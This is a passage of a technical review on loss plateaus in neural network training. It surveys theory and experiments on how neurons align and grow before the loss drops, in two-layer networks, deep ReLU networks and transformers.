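The same effect is harmful when the task depends on the missing details. In an earlier paper, Boursier and Flammarion showed that condensation can leave a network permanently unable to fit its training data, even with more than enough neurons. In that case, the flat period is not followed by a drop in loss.

Training can also stall temporarily after the neurons have chosen their directions. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, studied a classifier with fixed output weights on an unbalanced dataset made of copies of two points, one for each class, separated by a small angle $\Delta$. More than half of the neurons soon stop responding to either point and never change again. The remaining neurons with positive output weights turn towards a label-weighted average of the data, which activates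 them on both points, so the network assigns every example to the larger class. In a simulation with four times as many positive as negative examples and an angle of 12 degrees, the neurons had condensed by time 200, but accuracy stayed at 80% until about time 50,000. In the theory, the length of this plateau is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the angle quadruples it.

This is a plateau in accuracy, and it comes after condensation. The directions that form first separate the classes so poorly that the network takes a long time to correct the result. Early alignment therefore supports claim (b) only if the task needs those directions, and a measure that only shows neurons clustering can't establish that.

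### From condensation to a second plateau

Chen and colleagues tracked condensation through the first drop in the loss and into the next plateau. They assumed a smooth activation function similar to tanh and a target that has some linear correlation with the inputs. Each of the network's $m$ neurons starts with weights of typical size $m^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1/2$.

Near zero, tanh is nearly linear, so each neuron's output weight and its input weight along the correlated direction at first grow together as $e^t$, as in a linear network. Let $K$ be the sum over neurons of the product of these two weights. Chen and colleagues show that $K$ approximately follows the sigmoid curve of the two-weight network with $s = 1$. The growing part of $K$ starts at about $m \times m^{-2\alpha}$ and increases as $e^{2t}$, so it gets close to 1 at about $t = \frac{2\alpha-1}{2}\log m$. For 1,000 neurons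 and $\alpha = 1$, that is about 3.5. Chen and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the time when the descent ends grows linearly with both $\alpha$ and $\log m$.

At the end of this descent, the growing weights of each neuron are only of order $m^{-1/2}$. In a wide network, each neuron still operates on the nearly straight part of its activation function, so the neurons together compute only the linear part of the target. The terms that drove the growth are all proportional to $1-K$, so they have almost vanished, and the network is near a critical point. Chen and colleagues proved that this second plateau lasts longer than any fixed multiple of $\log m$. They used experiments and heuristic reasoning to argue that the network leaves the plateau as the weights, which had come to point the same way, separate again.

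### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of independent neurons into an algorithm that predicts which neuron grows next, when, and how far the loss then falls. The algorithm applies to two-layer networks whose activation function is zero at zero. It divides neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output.

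Let $\theta_i$ be the vector of all weights of neuron $i$, both input and output, and let $f_i(x;\theta_i)$ be its contribution to the output. The residual $r(x)$ is the target minus the combined output of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron measures how well its contribution matches this residual:

$$U_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x;\theta_i)\cdot r(x)\big].$$

While a neuron's weights are small, adding it to the network lowers the loss by approximately its utility. Training therefore adjusts each dormant neuron to increase its own utility, and the other dormant neurons have little effect on it.

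Now separate the neuron's magnitude $\|\theta_i\|$ from its direction $\bar\theta_i = \theta_i/\|\theta_i\|$. If multiplying all its weights by a small number $c$ multiplies the utility by $c^\kappa$, then $\kappa$ is the order of the utility, and

$$\frac{d\bar\theta_i}{dt} = \|\theta_i\|^{\kappa-2}\,P_i\nabla U_i(\bar\theta_i), \qquad \frac{d\|\theta_i\|}{dt} = \kappa\,\|\theta_i\|^{\kappa-1}\,U_i(\bar\theta_i).$$

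Here $P_i$ removes the part of the gradient that points along the neuron, leaving the part that turns it. The factor $\kappa$ appears because the slope of $c^\kappa$ at $c = 1$ is $\kappa$. A tanh neuron has order 2 when the residual has some linear correlation with the inputs, because the neuron's contribution is then roughly an input weight times an output weight. With a quadratic activation function, the input weights enter twice, so the order is 3.

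To find when a neuron becomes active, add up its utility over time:

$$S_i(t) = \int_0^t \kappa\,U_i(\bar\theta_i(s))\,ds.$$

The neuron reaches magnitude 1 when this accumulated utility equals $\log(1/\|\theta_i(0)\|)$ for $\kappa = 2$, or $(\|\theta_i(0)\|^{2-\kappa} - 1)/(\kappa-2)$ for $\kappa > 2$. Kunin and colleagues call this moment the jump time. The first neuron to jump is not always the best aligned at that moment, because a larger starting weight or a more favorable starting direction also makes a neuron jump earlier.

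The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. It starts with every neuron dormant, so the residual is the target itself.
2. It turns each dormant neuron to increase its utility until one of them reaches its jump time. The loss is constant during this step, which represents a plateau.
3. It moves that neuron to the active group and lets all the active neurons minimise the loss together. This step represents the drop, and the algorithm treats it as instantaneous compared with the plateau.
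4. It computes the new residual and returns to step 2, with the remaining dormant neurons keeping the directions and magnitudes they had reached. It stops when no dormant neurons are left or the loss is at a local minimum.

A neuron can also become dormant again if step 3 shrinks its weights back towards zero.

Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure matches gradient flow in one setting, the diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input coordinate by the product $u_iv_i$ of its own pair of weights. Pesme and Flammarion had already worked out the exact sequence of saddle points and jump times for these networks, and Kunin and colleagues showed that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the procedure produces the same sequence. The accumulated utility contains the function $\log\cosh$, which also describes the growth of the ReLU neuron above. For large $x$, $\log\cosh x$ is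 almost $x - \log 2$, so turning adds only a fixed delay. This delay becomes negligible compared with a wait proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the initialisation scale.

For fully connected linear networks, the corresponding statement is a conjecture. It gives explicit loss levels and jump times for a network that learns one mode at a time, even when the inputs are not whitened, and simulations agreed well with it. It is not known whether the algorithm converges to gradient flow in general, and Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves often have no visible steps.

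### Fourier features in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, or Fourier features, and combine them through trigonometric identities. Kunin and colleagues used their algorithm to explain how these features form.

Each number $a$ is encoded as $x_a$, a fixed list of $p$ values (the template) shifted by $a$ places. The template is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and the size of its Fourier coefficient $\hat x[k]$ measures how strongly frequency $k$ is present. Each neuron computes $(u\cdot x_a + v\cdot x_b)^2\,w$, where $u$ and $v$ are its input weights for the two numbers and $w$ is its output weights.

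The utility of a dormant neuron can be written as a sum with one term per frequency. Kunin and colleagues proved that this sum is highest when $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency $\xi$, with their phases related by one equation. The maximum is proportional to $|\hat x[\xi]|^3$. There are no other local maxima, so a neuron with enough time to change direction will end up at this frequency from almost any starting direction.

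When at least six neurons at frequency $\xi$ are active, they can learn the component at that frequency perfectly. The residual then has the same form as before, without $\xi$, so the remaining neurons turn towards the next strongest frequency. In one simulation with $p = 20$ and 18 neurons, the template had coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients still to be learned, so the first drop should leave 24% of the initial loss and the second 5%. For dormant neurons of the same size, the minimum wait for a frequency is proportional to $1/|\hat x[k]|^3$, so halving a coefficient makes this wait eight times as long.

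The analysis assumes for simplicity that a whole group of neurons activates at once, although the algorithm activates them one at a time. The predicted order also requires the template's coefficients to be unequal. The common "one-hot" code, a single 1 among zeros, contains all frequencies equally, so the theory does not predict which comes first.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer sequences and to other operations, such as combining rotations and reflections of a polygon. Two-layer networks again learn one component at a time, in an order set by the encoding. Kunin and colleagues had proved for modular addition that already aligned neurons stay aligned while they grow. Marchetti and colleagues assume this in the general case, and their experiments support it. The assumption matters for claim (c) because growth alone explains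 the drop in loss only if the directions stay fixed while the neurons grow.

### How the plateau divides between turning and growing

Kunin and colleagues point out that a small neuron turns much faster than its magnitude grows in absolute terms, because the equation for its direction contains one power fewer of the magnitude. Dividing the growth equation by $\|\theta_i\|$ gives a relative growth rate of $\kappa\|\theta_i\|^{\kappa-2}U_i$, which has the same power of the magnitude as the turning speed, so turning and relative growth speed up together.

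The two stages separate for the same reason as in linear networks. The weights grow by a fixed factor while they turn, but the smaller they start, the more they must grow to affect the output. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that this also holds for a whole deep ReLU network, which follows the same pair of equations near zero, with the number of layers $L$ in place of $\kappa$.

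How long this growth takes depends on $\kappa$. Suppose a neuron's magnitude $n$ starts at 0.001 and, for simplicity, its utility is constant at $1/\kappa$. Then $dn/dt = n^{\kappa-1}$.

| Order $\kappa$ | Time to reach magnitude 1 | Share of time spent going from 0.001 to 0.01 | Share of time spent going from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 999 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 4 | about 500,000 | 99% | 0.01% |

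If the direction needs tenfold growth to settle, as in the ReLU example, then at order 2 it settles a third of the way through the plateau when the weights start at a thousandth, and a sixth of the way through when they start at a millionth. The weights grow exponentially for the rest of the plateau but are still too small to change the loss noticeably. At order 3, the same tenfold growth takes up 90% of the plateau, however small the initial weights are, so the neuron turns for most of the plateau and then grows rapidly at the end. The real share is even larger, because the utility is lower before the neuron has found its direction.

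Halfway through a plateau, the directions should therefore already be in place at order 2 if the initial weights are small. At order 3, the magnitude has only doubled by then, and the neuron may still be far from its final direction. An alignment curve that keeps rising until just before the loss drops is therefore compatible with claim (b) in a higher-order network, but at order 2 it would be evidence against the simple two-stage account.

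Differences in initial size also matter more at higher order. If two neurons have the same direction and utility but one starts twice as large, the ratio between them stays at two at order 2, so they become active almost together. At order 3, the smaller one has only doubled by the time the larger one reaches magnitude 1. Assuming that a group of Fourier neurons activates at once therefore leaves out part of the process at order 3.

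The order $\kappa$ can change during a run. In the network of Chen and colleagues, the first drop in the loss removes the linear part of the target from the residual. The remaining forces are third order in the weights, which corresponds to $\kappa = 4$. This would explain why the second plateau is much longer than the first, where $\kappa = 2$.

### Useful features before the drop

Settled directions are of little use unless they help the network predict. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, September 2026) tests this separately by fitting new output weights to the hidden features at different points in training, with the same limits on the weights' size each time. The new weights do not affect training and only measure how well a better readout could already predict from the features.

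Kumar measures direction using the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over all inputs, is a matrix whose top eigenvectors are the input directions that affect the output most. The alignment score compares these with the directions on which the target depends. It is the squared cosine of the largest angle between the two sets, so it equals 1 only if the network has found every direction the target depends on. Multiplying the output by a constant does not change the score.

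The main theorem covers two-layer ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks in which all the weights train together from small random values. It says that, with high probability, there is a moment during the plateau when

- the loss is still close to its starting value of 1,
- the alignment score has risen by at least ½,
- the refit error, the error with new output weights, has fallen by more than 0.399.

In the proof, the refit error goes from almost 1 to about 0.6, so the features are useful by then but far from sufficient.

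The assumptions are strict. The inputs must be Gaussian, and every step must use the exact gradient over the whole input distribution, as if the data were unlimited. The target must be a sum of functions from a particular family, each depending on the input only through its component $t$ along one direction. The simplest function in the family is $(t^3-3t)/\sqrt6$. These targets have no linear correlation with the inputs, so the results of Chen and colleagues don't cover them. The order is still 2, because doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron, including its bias, quadruples its contribution whatever the target is.

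The theorem also guarantees that the loss later falls below every value it had on the plateau, but the guaranteed drop is tiny. For a single cubic target, the formula gives a drop of less than a ten-millionth of the starting loss. The result is strong evidence for claim (b) in this setting, but it provides little information about the size or speed of the drop.

Kumar's experiments used much smaller networks, with 16 inputs and 32 ReLU neurons, on 21 targets. One target multiplies one input by the SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, of another. Over 50 initialisations, the average alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 by update 200, and the average refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss stayed close to 1. The initial refit error shows that random features were already somewhat useful. The neurons aligned with the correct two-dimensional plane, but many of them mixed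 the two inputs instead of specialising in one.

The theorem does not cover this target because the target is a product of two inputs. Kumar also warns against using the conditions on width and dimension to choose practical network sizes, since they show only that suitable networks exist. The required initial weights and step size can be exponentially small in the training time, which is already long. The experiments at ordinary scales illustrate the mechanism but do not meet these conditions.

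Kumar proves a further theorem for SwiGLU layers, in which each neuron multiplies an output weight, a smooth gate and a second function of the input. For targets with a linear or quadratic part, the product of these three small quantities gives an order of 3. If the lowest part of the target is cubic, the order is 4. In both cases, the output's most sensitive direction moves as close as desired to the relevant subspace while the loss is flat. With initial weights of scale $\varepsilon$, the proof shows this alignment at times proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, respectively, the same powers as in the formula for the jump time. These times are not estimates of when the plateau ends. The theorem guarantees alignment of only one direction, even if the target depends on several. For these layers, it is still an open question whether the loss must later fall.

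### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, the neurons of one layer depend on those of another, so they no longer move independently. Bantzis and colleagues therefore treat all the weights as a single vector. Near zero, multiplying every weight in an $L$-layer ReLU network without biases by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. The vector turns until it reaches an escape direction, along which it can grow without turning further. Each escape direction has a speed, and the fastest is called optimal.

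Their main result is that the deeper layers in the optimal escape direction are nearly rank one. Each of these layers passes on essentially a single pattern, and its ReLUs hardly change the signal. In layer $\ell$, the ratio of the largest singular value to the next is at least of order $\ell^{1/4}$. This bound grows slowly, doubling only when $\ell$ increases sixteenfold, and the theorem does not constrain the first few layers.

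An escape direction with rank two in the first layer can be faster than any with rank one in every layer. Bantzis and colleagues showed this for a three-layer network and eight points spaced evenly around a circle with alternating labels. The best direction with rank one in every layer has an escape speed of 0.414, while one with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. In simulations that kept the total size of the weights fixed, training found the faster direction more often in wider networks. In deep linear networks, however, every layer has rank one in the first escape.

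The theorem describes the fastest way out but does not prove that training finds it. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks do find it, but note that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, even with a single hidden layer. The search might require an exponential number of neurons.

They also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small initial weights. After it left the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. This fits their conjecture that deep ReLU networks move from saddle to saddle, adding patterns as they go, although their proof covers only the escape from the first saddle. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so clear stages in these networks may require depth as well as small initial weights.

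## What has been measured inside transformers and other deep networks while the loss is flat?

Researchers can track every weight in proofs about small networks, but this is impractical for deep networks trained on harder tasks. Instead, they measure what the deep network computes at different points along a plateau, or change one part of the network and see whether the plateau gets longer or shorter.

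Most of these experiments use transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as digits or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each position. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and these comparisons determine how much of each position's value vector it copies. A small feedforward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

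### Intermediate results before the drop

Naidu and colleagues trained 18,544 transformers on their ten tasks, with computing budgets from $10^9$ to $10^{15}$ operations, and up to $10^{16}$ for multiplication. They searched over model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates to find the best validation loss at each budget. They never repeated an example within a run.

In four of the six tasks with clear phases, the best loss stayed roughly constant and then fell close to zero. These tasks were binary addition, choosing the largest set of non-overlapping activities, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and taking a majority vote among four groups of bits. In multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point, the loss declined slowly before it fell fast. The remaining four tasks also involved graphs, and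 some of them showed two phases when the amount of data varied but the model size did not. The largest-sum task has no plateau when the lists are short, and the conference version of the paper puts the limit at 16 numbers.

To look for hidden progress, Naidu and colleagues listed the intermediate values a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carries in addition or the queue of points a search has yet to explore. They trained simple models called linear probes to predict these values from the network's activations. Each combination of layer and position had its own probe, trained on 10,000 examples the network had not seen.

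A feature is quiet if the network learns it before the loss drops, and loud if it appears during or after the drop. The quiet features included the carry in addition and multiplication, the queue in breadth-first search, and, in the task of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers, whether the previous number was negative. In that last task, the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number was loud. Quiet features also appeared within single training runs, so they are not an artifact of comparing separately trained models.

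This progress was uneven across the sequence, coming first at early positions in the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks and at late positions in breadth-first search. The evidence covers only four of the six tasks, because the one feature probed in activity selection was loud and the paper lists no probed feature for the majority vote.

A network learning to add can compute the carry without lowering its loss. Each output bit of a sum, except the last, depends on the two input bits at that place and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1. If the inputs are random, a network that has computed the carry and uses only one of the input bits still has only a 50% chance of predicting the output bit correctly. Naidu and colleagues suggest this kind of all-or-nothing structure as one reason for the flat loss. This explanation doesn't depend on small weights, so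 a quiet feature could be large in magnitude and still leave the loss unchanged.

### Does the trained network use these features?

A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed features from the activations and measured the damage. If a probe computes $w\cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$, they replaced $x$ with

$$x^* = x - \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

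which is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided between its two answers. For comparison, they also removed random directions. The losses below come from Naidu and colleagues' preprint, and the changes in accuracy, which are relative to removing a random direction, come from the conference version.

| Task and size | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
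|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8\times10^{-10}$ | −41 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.030 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | −50 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | $8.0\times10^{-10}$ | 0.046 | $2.2\times10^{-8}$ | −75 |
| Addition, 16 bits | first operand | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $8.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | first operand | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | −93 |
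| Addition, 64 bits | first operand | $8.0\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0032 | $4.9\times10^{-7}$ | −6 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 | −20 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | first operand | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 | −4 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 | −44 |

A loss of 0.031 is consistent with the 41-point fall in accuracy because it is an average over the 18 output tokens of a 16-bit sum. The total loss is about 0.56 per sum, which corresponds to a 57% chance of getting the whole sum right.

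The first operand is the bit of the first number that the network needs for its next output. Removing it had no effect at 16 bits in either addition or multiplication, although a probe could read it. In 32-bit addition, removing it made nearly every answer wrong, but at 64 bits it did only modest damage. A network may hold several copies of an input bit or look the bit up again later, so deleting one direction does not always remove the information. The first operand also appears among the loud features in the paper's plots, which makes it a weaker example of hidden progress than the carry.

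The losses before removal show that the networks were already trained, and that those doing addition were past the drop. The removals therefore show that a network that can add relies on a carry, but not that the carry it formed during the plateau led to the drop. In many cases the probes became less accurate after the drop, though they stayed better than the random baseline, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations. A direct test would remove the early carry during the plateau, keep it out, and check whether the loss still dropped at the same point in training.

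### Attention as a bottleneck

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu intervened during training. In their main task, the network receives 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 256 new sequences at every step.

During the plateau, the network had a partial solution that copied the first number correctly, which requires no addition, but failed on the rest. Partial solutions appeared in other tasks too. When adding four-digit numbers, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is the final carry (0 or 1). Unlike the inner carries, this one is part of the output, so learning it lowers the loss immediately.

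The rest of the output was mostly repetition. Within about 50 steps, the share of output tokens that matched the next one rose to about 0.8. Over the same steps, the hidden vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. The untrained network did not show this collapse. The vectors entering the attention layer were not nearly parallel, so the collapse arose after that layer.

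One measure of progress in attention was the share of total attention that goes to the correct positions. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely moved, and repetition and similarity fell. Like kernel alignment, the share does not depend on overall size, so its early rise supports claim (b).

Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention values at the correct positions by a constant throughout training. With a factor of 10, the network learned sooner and its cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 kept it in the collapsed state for longer. These tests show that attention affects the length of the plateau. They cannot separate the effect of direction from that of growth, because multiplying the correct values changes both their size and their share of the total.

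In another test, they took some parts from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random weights:

- With the final embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and the final key and query weights, the plateau disappeared, and the cosine similarity peaked at about 0.45.
- Adding the final value and output weights of the attention layer sped up learning slightly and reduced the peak to about 0.15.
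- With only the final MLP, or only the final embeddings and output layer, the plateau and the collapse remained.

The slow part of this task was therefore learning which positions to attend to. The same network had no loss plateau when the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, and only a very brief one when it had to copy or reverse the sequence. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention takes so long to learn in the harder tasks, or why the network collapses. They found similar collapse in the first few hundred steps of language-model pretraining.

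Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on its own set of three input bits. The total loss showed long plateaus with sharp drops, and plotting the loss of each output bit separately showed that the network learned one bit at each drop. When they added a constant to the attention scores at the correct positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

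Their attention maps are weaker evidence of gradual hidden progress. For the drop they examined most closely, two heads had roughly uniform attention at step 2,500 and the correct pattern by step 3,000, after the loss for that bit had fallen. Attention can therefore be the bottleneck even if it changes at about the same time as the loss.

They also copied attention patterns between checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models. They took the first checkpoint that could complete a repeated sequence and copied the patterns of its 16 most influential heads into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer, so the earlier model already had everything else it needed for the task. However, the two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the earlier model may have developed the rest only recently. Across ten runs of each model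 size with different random seeds, the ability appeared at very different times, and in some smaller models it never appeared.

### A plateau at log K

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, designed a task in which the height of the plateau is known in advance. Each string of six characters has $K$ possible answers, and a short selector says which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than give all $K$ answers the same probability, which is the marginal distribution. This gives a loss of $\log K$, or about 3.0 for $K = 20$. The loss can fall to zero only if the network uses the selector.

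The training loss of a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights fell to $\log K$ within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and then dropped almost to zero. The plateau was within a few percent of $\log K$ for values of $K$ from 3 to 36. The strings and answers were random, so the network had to memorise a table. With $K = 20$, it was trained on each of its 20,000 examples at least 20 times before the loss dropped.

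To find out when the selector begins to matter, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and measured how much the loss rose. On average, the rise first exceeded 0.1 about halfway through the wait. This happened so early partly because the threshold is low. It is only about 3% of $\log 20$, whereas the wait ends when the loss has fallen by half. The network's answers had also begun to improve by then, though this was hard to see on a plot of the loss. With $K = 20$, a network that ignores the selector is right 5% of the time, but accuracy was 8.3% about halfway through the wait and 19.2% three quarters of the way through.

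Sahasrabudhe attributes the transition to a head in the first layer that routes information from the selector. Setting its output to zero raised the loss by about 0.02 before the transition and by 1.4 to 1.7 during it. The evidence for a single routing head is mixed. With $K = 10$, removing any of the four heads in the first layer raised the loss by between 1.27 and 1.41, and one head clearly mattered more than the others only with $K = 20$. The tests before the transition found no head that the network relied on, so the claim that the routing head forms during the plateau rests mainly on the results with shuffled selectors.

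The loss dropped for all the strings together. Halfway through the wait, none of 200 sampled strings had reached 80% accuracy, but by one and a half times the wait, 99% of them had for $K = 10$ and 87% for $K = 20$. This suggests that the network learned one way to use the selector that worked for every string.

The length of the plateau depended on the number of examples and not on $K$. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps for every $K$ from 5 to 36, and with 20,000 it lasted about 3,950. Higher learning rates made it longer. For $K = 20$, it grew from 2,100 steps at a rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002, and at 0.005 the network never left the plateau. By contrast, in Saad and Solla's analysis of small learning rates, a higher rate shortened the plateau.

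Sahasrabudhe explains the plateau as a saddle point with a very shallow way out, where noise from random batches keeps knocking the network off course. The measured curvature is consistent with this. The loss curved downwards in at least one direction, but hundreds of times less sharply than it curved upwards in the steepest one. Successive changes to the weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.04 on the plateau, almost like a random walk, and about 0.8 during the drop. But a higher learning rate also means larger steps, and Sahasrabudhe did not vary the noise alone.

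Most of these results come from a single seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait before the loss dropped was between 22% and 71% of the mean. Smaller batches increased the number of examples processed before the drop by a factor of up to 1.8, but variation between seeds could easily explain this. The effect of the learning rate is better supported. With three seeds and $K = 20$, the mean wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003.

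The loss also stalled at $\log K$ and then dropped in recurrent networks and gated MLPs, neither of which uses attention. Slow attention therefore explains the plateaus of particular transformers, but not all plateaus of this kind.

### Why keys and queries start late

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, explain mathematically why attention may lag behind the rest of a transformer. They studied one layer with very small initial weights of size $\varepsilon$. At first, the products of keys and queries are so small that attention is nearly uniform across positions. The output then depends on the value matrix and the two MLP matrices, so the leading term in the loss contains three factors of size $\varepsilon$. The keys and queries first affect the loss through a term with five such factors, so their gradients are much smaller.

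In the first stage, the value matrix therefore changes while the keys and queries stay almost still. Its columns condense towards the sum of the input vectors weighted by their labels. When these outer weights have almost stopped changing, the key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ obey

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = F\,W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = F^\top W_Q,$$

where $F$ depends on the data and on the outer weights. As in the two-weight network, the two matrices amplify each other, fastest along the strongest singular direction of $F$, until that direction dominates both and each matrix is close to rank one. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse.

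They observed the same order in a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic data. The loss fell quickly while the outer weights condensed. During the long plateau that followed, those weights kept their directions while the keys and queries grew and collapsed in rank. A two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, behaved similarly. Claims (b) and (c) may have to be tested separately for each part of a network, because the first condensation occurs while the loss is falling and the plateau occurs during the selection stage of the attention weights.

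The theorems cover only binary classification. The proof of condensation requires the weights to meet a further condition, and nearly all of them did so within 200 steps in the synthetic experiment. The proof of rank collapse assumes that the outer weights settle before the keys and queries have grown. The experiments support this assumption but don't prove that it must hold. In the WikiText experiment, Chen and Luo left out layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales activations.

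The direction that attention selects first may differ from the one it finally uses. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which each token either repeats the previous one or is drawn at random with fixed frequencies. Only the current token helps predict the next. The outer weights first reach a saddle point where the network predicts the overall token frequencies and ignores the current token. The keys and queries then grow exponentially along one direction, which makes every position attend to the most frequent token.

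This focus later weakens as the embeddings change. Small differences among the rarer tokens then open up a new direction, which starts another cycle. Experiments on WikiText and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, showed similar cycles. A network on a plateau can therefore change in an organised way without moving towards the final solution. A measure that compares attention only with its final pattern could miss this first focus.

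### Features that become more alike

Collapse during a plateau also happens outside transformers. In *Trap of Feature Diversity in the Learning of MLPs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained nine-layer MLPs on images. While the loss was flat, the cosine similarity between hidden features of different classes kept rising, and it stopped rising when the loss began to fall. They saw the same pattern in a convolutional image network and a modified recurrent network, and on text and tabular data.

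While the loss was flat, the weight changes in each hidden layer were about ten times stronger along one common direction than along the next strongest. When the flat phase ended, the network classified only one or two classes much better than chance. Liu and colleagues propose that these classes shift the features of all the images in one direction, and that the similar features then move the weights further the same way. The process breaks down once the network has learned the dominant classes and the others begin to counteract them.

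Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that the features already lean slightly towards a common direction, so it explains how the similarity grows but not how it begins. It is also hard to test as a general claim, because they treat a loss that falls from the first epoch as having a very short first phase, and a loss that never falls as having an infinite one, so every loss curve fits. Batch normalisation, which subtracts the average feature, removed the rise in similarity, and larger initial weights reduced it.

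These results are consistent with the quiet features, because hidden vectors can be nearly parallel and still differ in ways that a linear probe can detect. A large component common to all inputs pushes the cosine similarity towards 1 without erasing the differences. For example, the vectors (6, 1) and (6, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.946, close to what Gopalani and Hu measured, yet a probe that reads the second coordinate can separate them perfectly.

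Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026), in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, trained a network on handwritten digits with direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to the hidden layers through fixed random weights instead of using the usual gradient. The loss stalled for several hundred updates at the level of a network that always predicts the class frequencies. During this plateau, the hidden vectors were nearly parallel, but a new linear readout fitted to them still identified 88.6% of the digits correctly.

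A readout fitted to the untrained network scored 89.3%, so the 88.6% is not evidence of progress hidden by the flat loss. The information survived the collapse, but training added nothing to it.

Collapse still slowed learning. The features now varied 5.9 times less between inputs, which cut the readout's effective learning rate by a factor of about 35, the square of 5.9. After 3,000 updates of gradient descent, a readout reached 20.0% accuracy on the collapsed features and 63.4% on the initial ones. When Reddy and colleagues centred the features and rescaled them to a standard size, accuracy rose to 80.1% and 82.9%. The features' directions were adequate, but the differences between inputs were too small, which resembles the time before the growth stage. Here, though, the cause was random feedback, which had pushed the hidden units to the flat ends of their activation function. An identical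 network trained with ordinary gradients passed the same loss level without pausing, so the plateau came from the training method.

### What the plateaus have in common

Most of these networks had learned something easy by the time their loss went flat. Sahasrabudhe's transformer had learned the $K$ possible answers, Gopalani and Hu's could copy the first number, and Liu and colleagues' MLPs could recognise one or two classes by the end of the phase. In the simplest version of silent alignment, by contrast, all the weights are tiny and the output is close to zero. These networks are more like a linear network at its later saddle points, where some modes have been learned and others are still near zero. Chen and Luo's transformer fits this description closely, since its outer weights have grown and its keys and queries have not. The other experiments didn't separate the weights in this way,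 so for them the resemblance is only suggestive.

The loss level can show which easy solution a network has found, as it does at $\log K$, but not whether the network is about to find a better one. Sahasrabudhe also trained a two-layer linear network on the selector task. Its loss stayed at $\log K$ for 30,000 steps, and shuffling the selectors never changed it, because a linear network cannot combine the selector with the string as the task requires. In a harder version with two selectors and 200 answers per string, a transformer's loss was still at $\log 200$ when the experiment ended after 100,000 steps. The flat loss curve does not show whether the transformer was making hidden progress.

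## Is the drop caused by features growing in magnitude?

Finding hidden progress during a plateau does not show why the plateau ends. Claim (c) is that the useful directions are already in place by then, and that the loss drops because features grow along them.

### What the claim predicts

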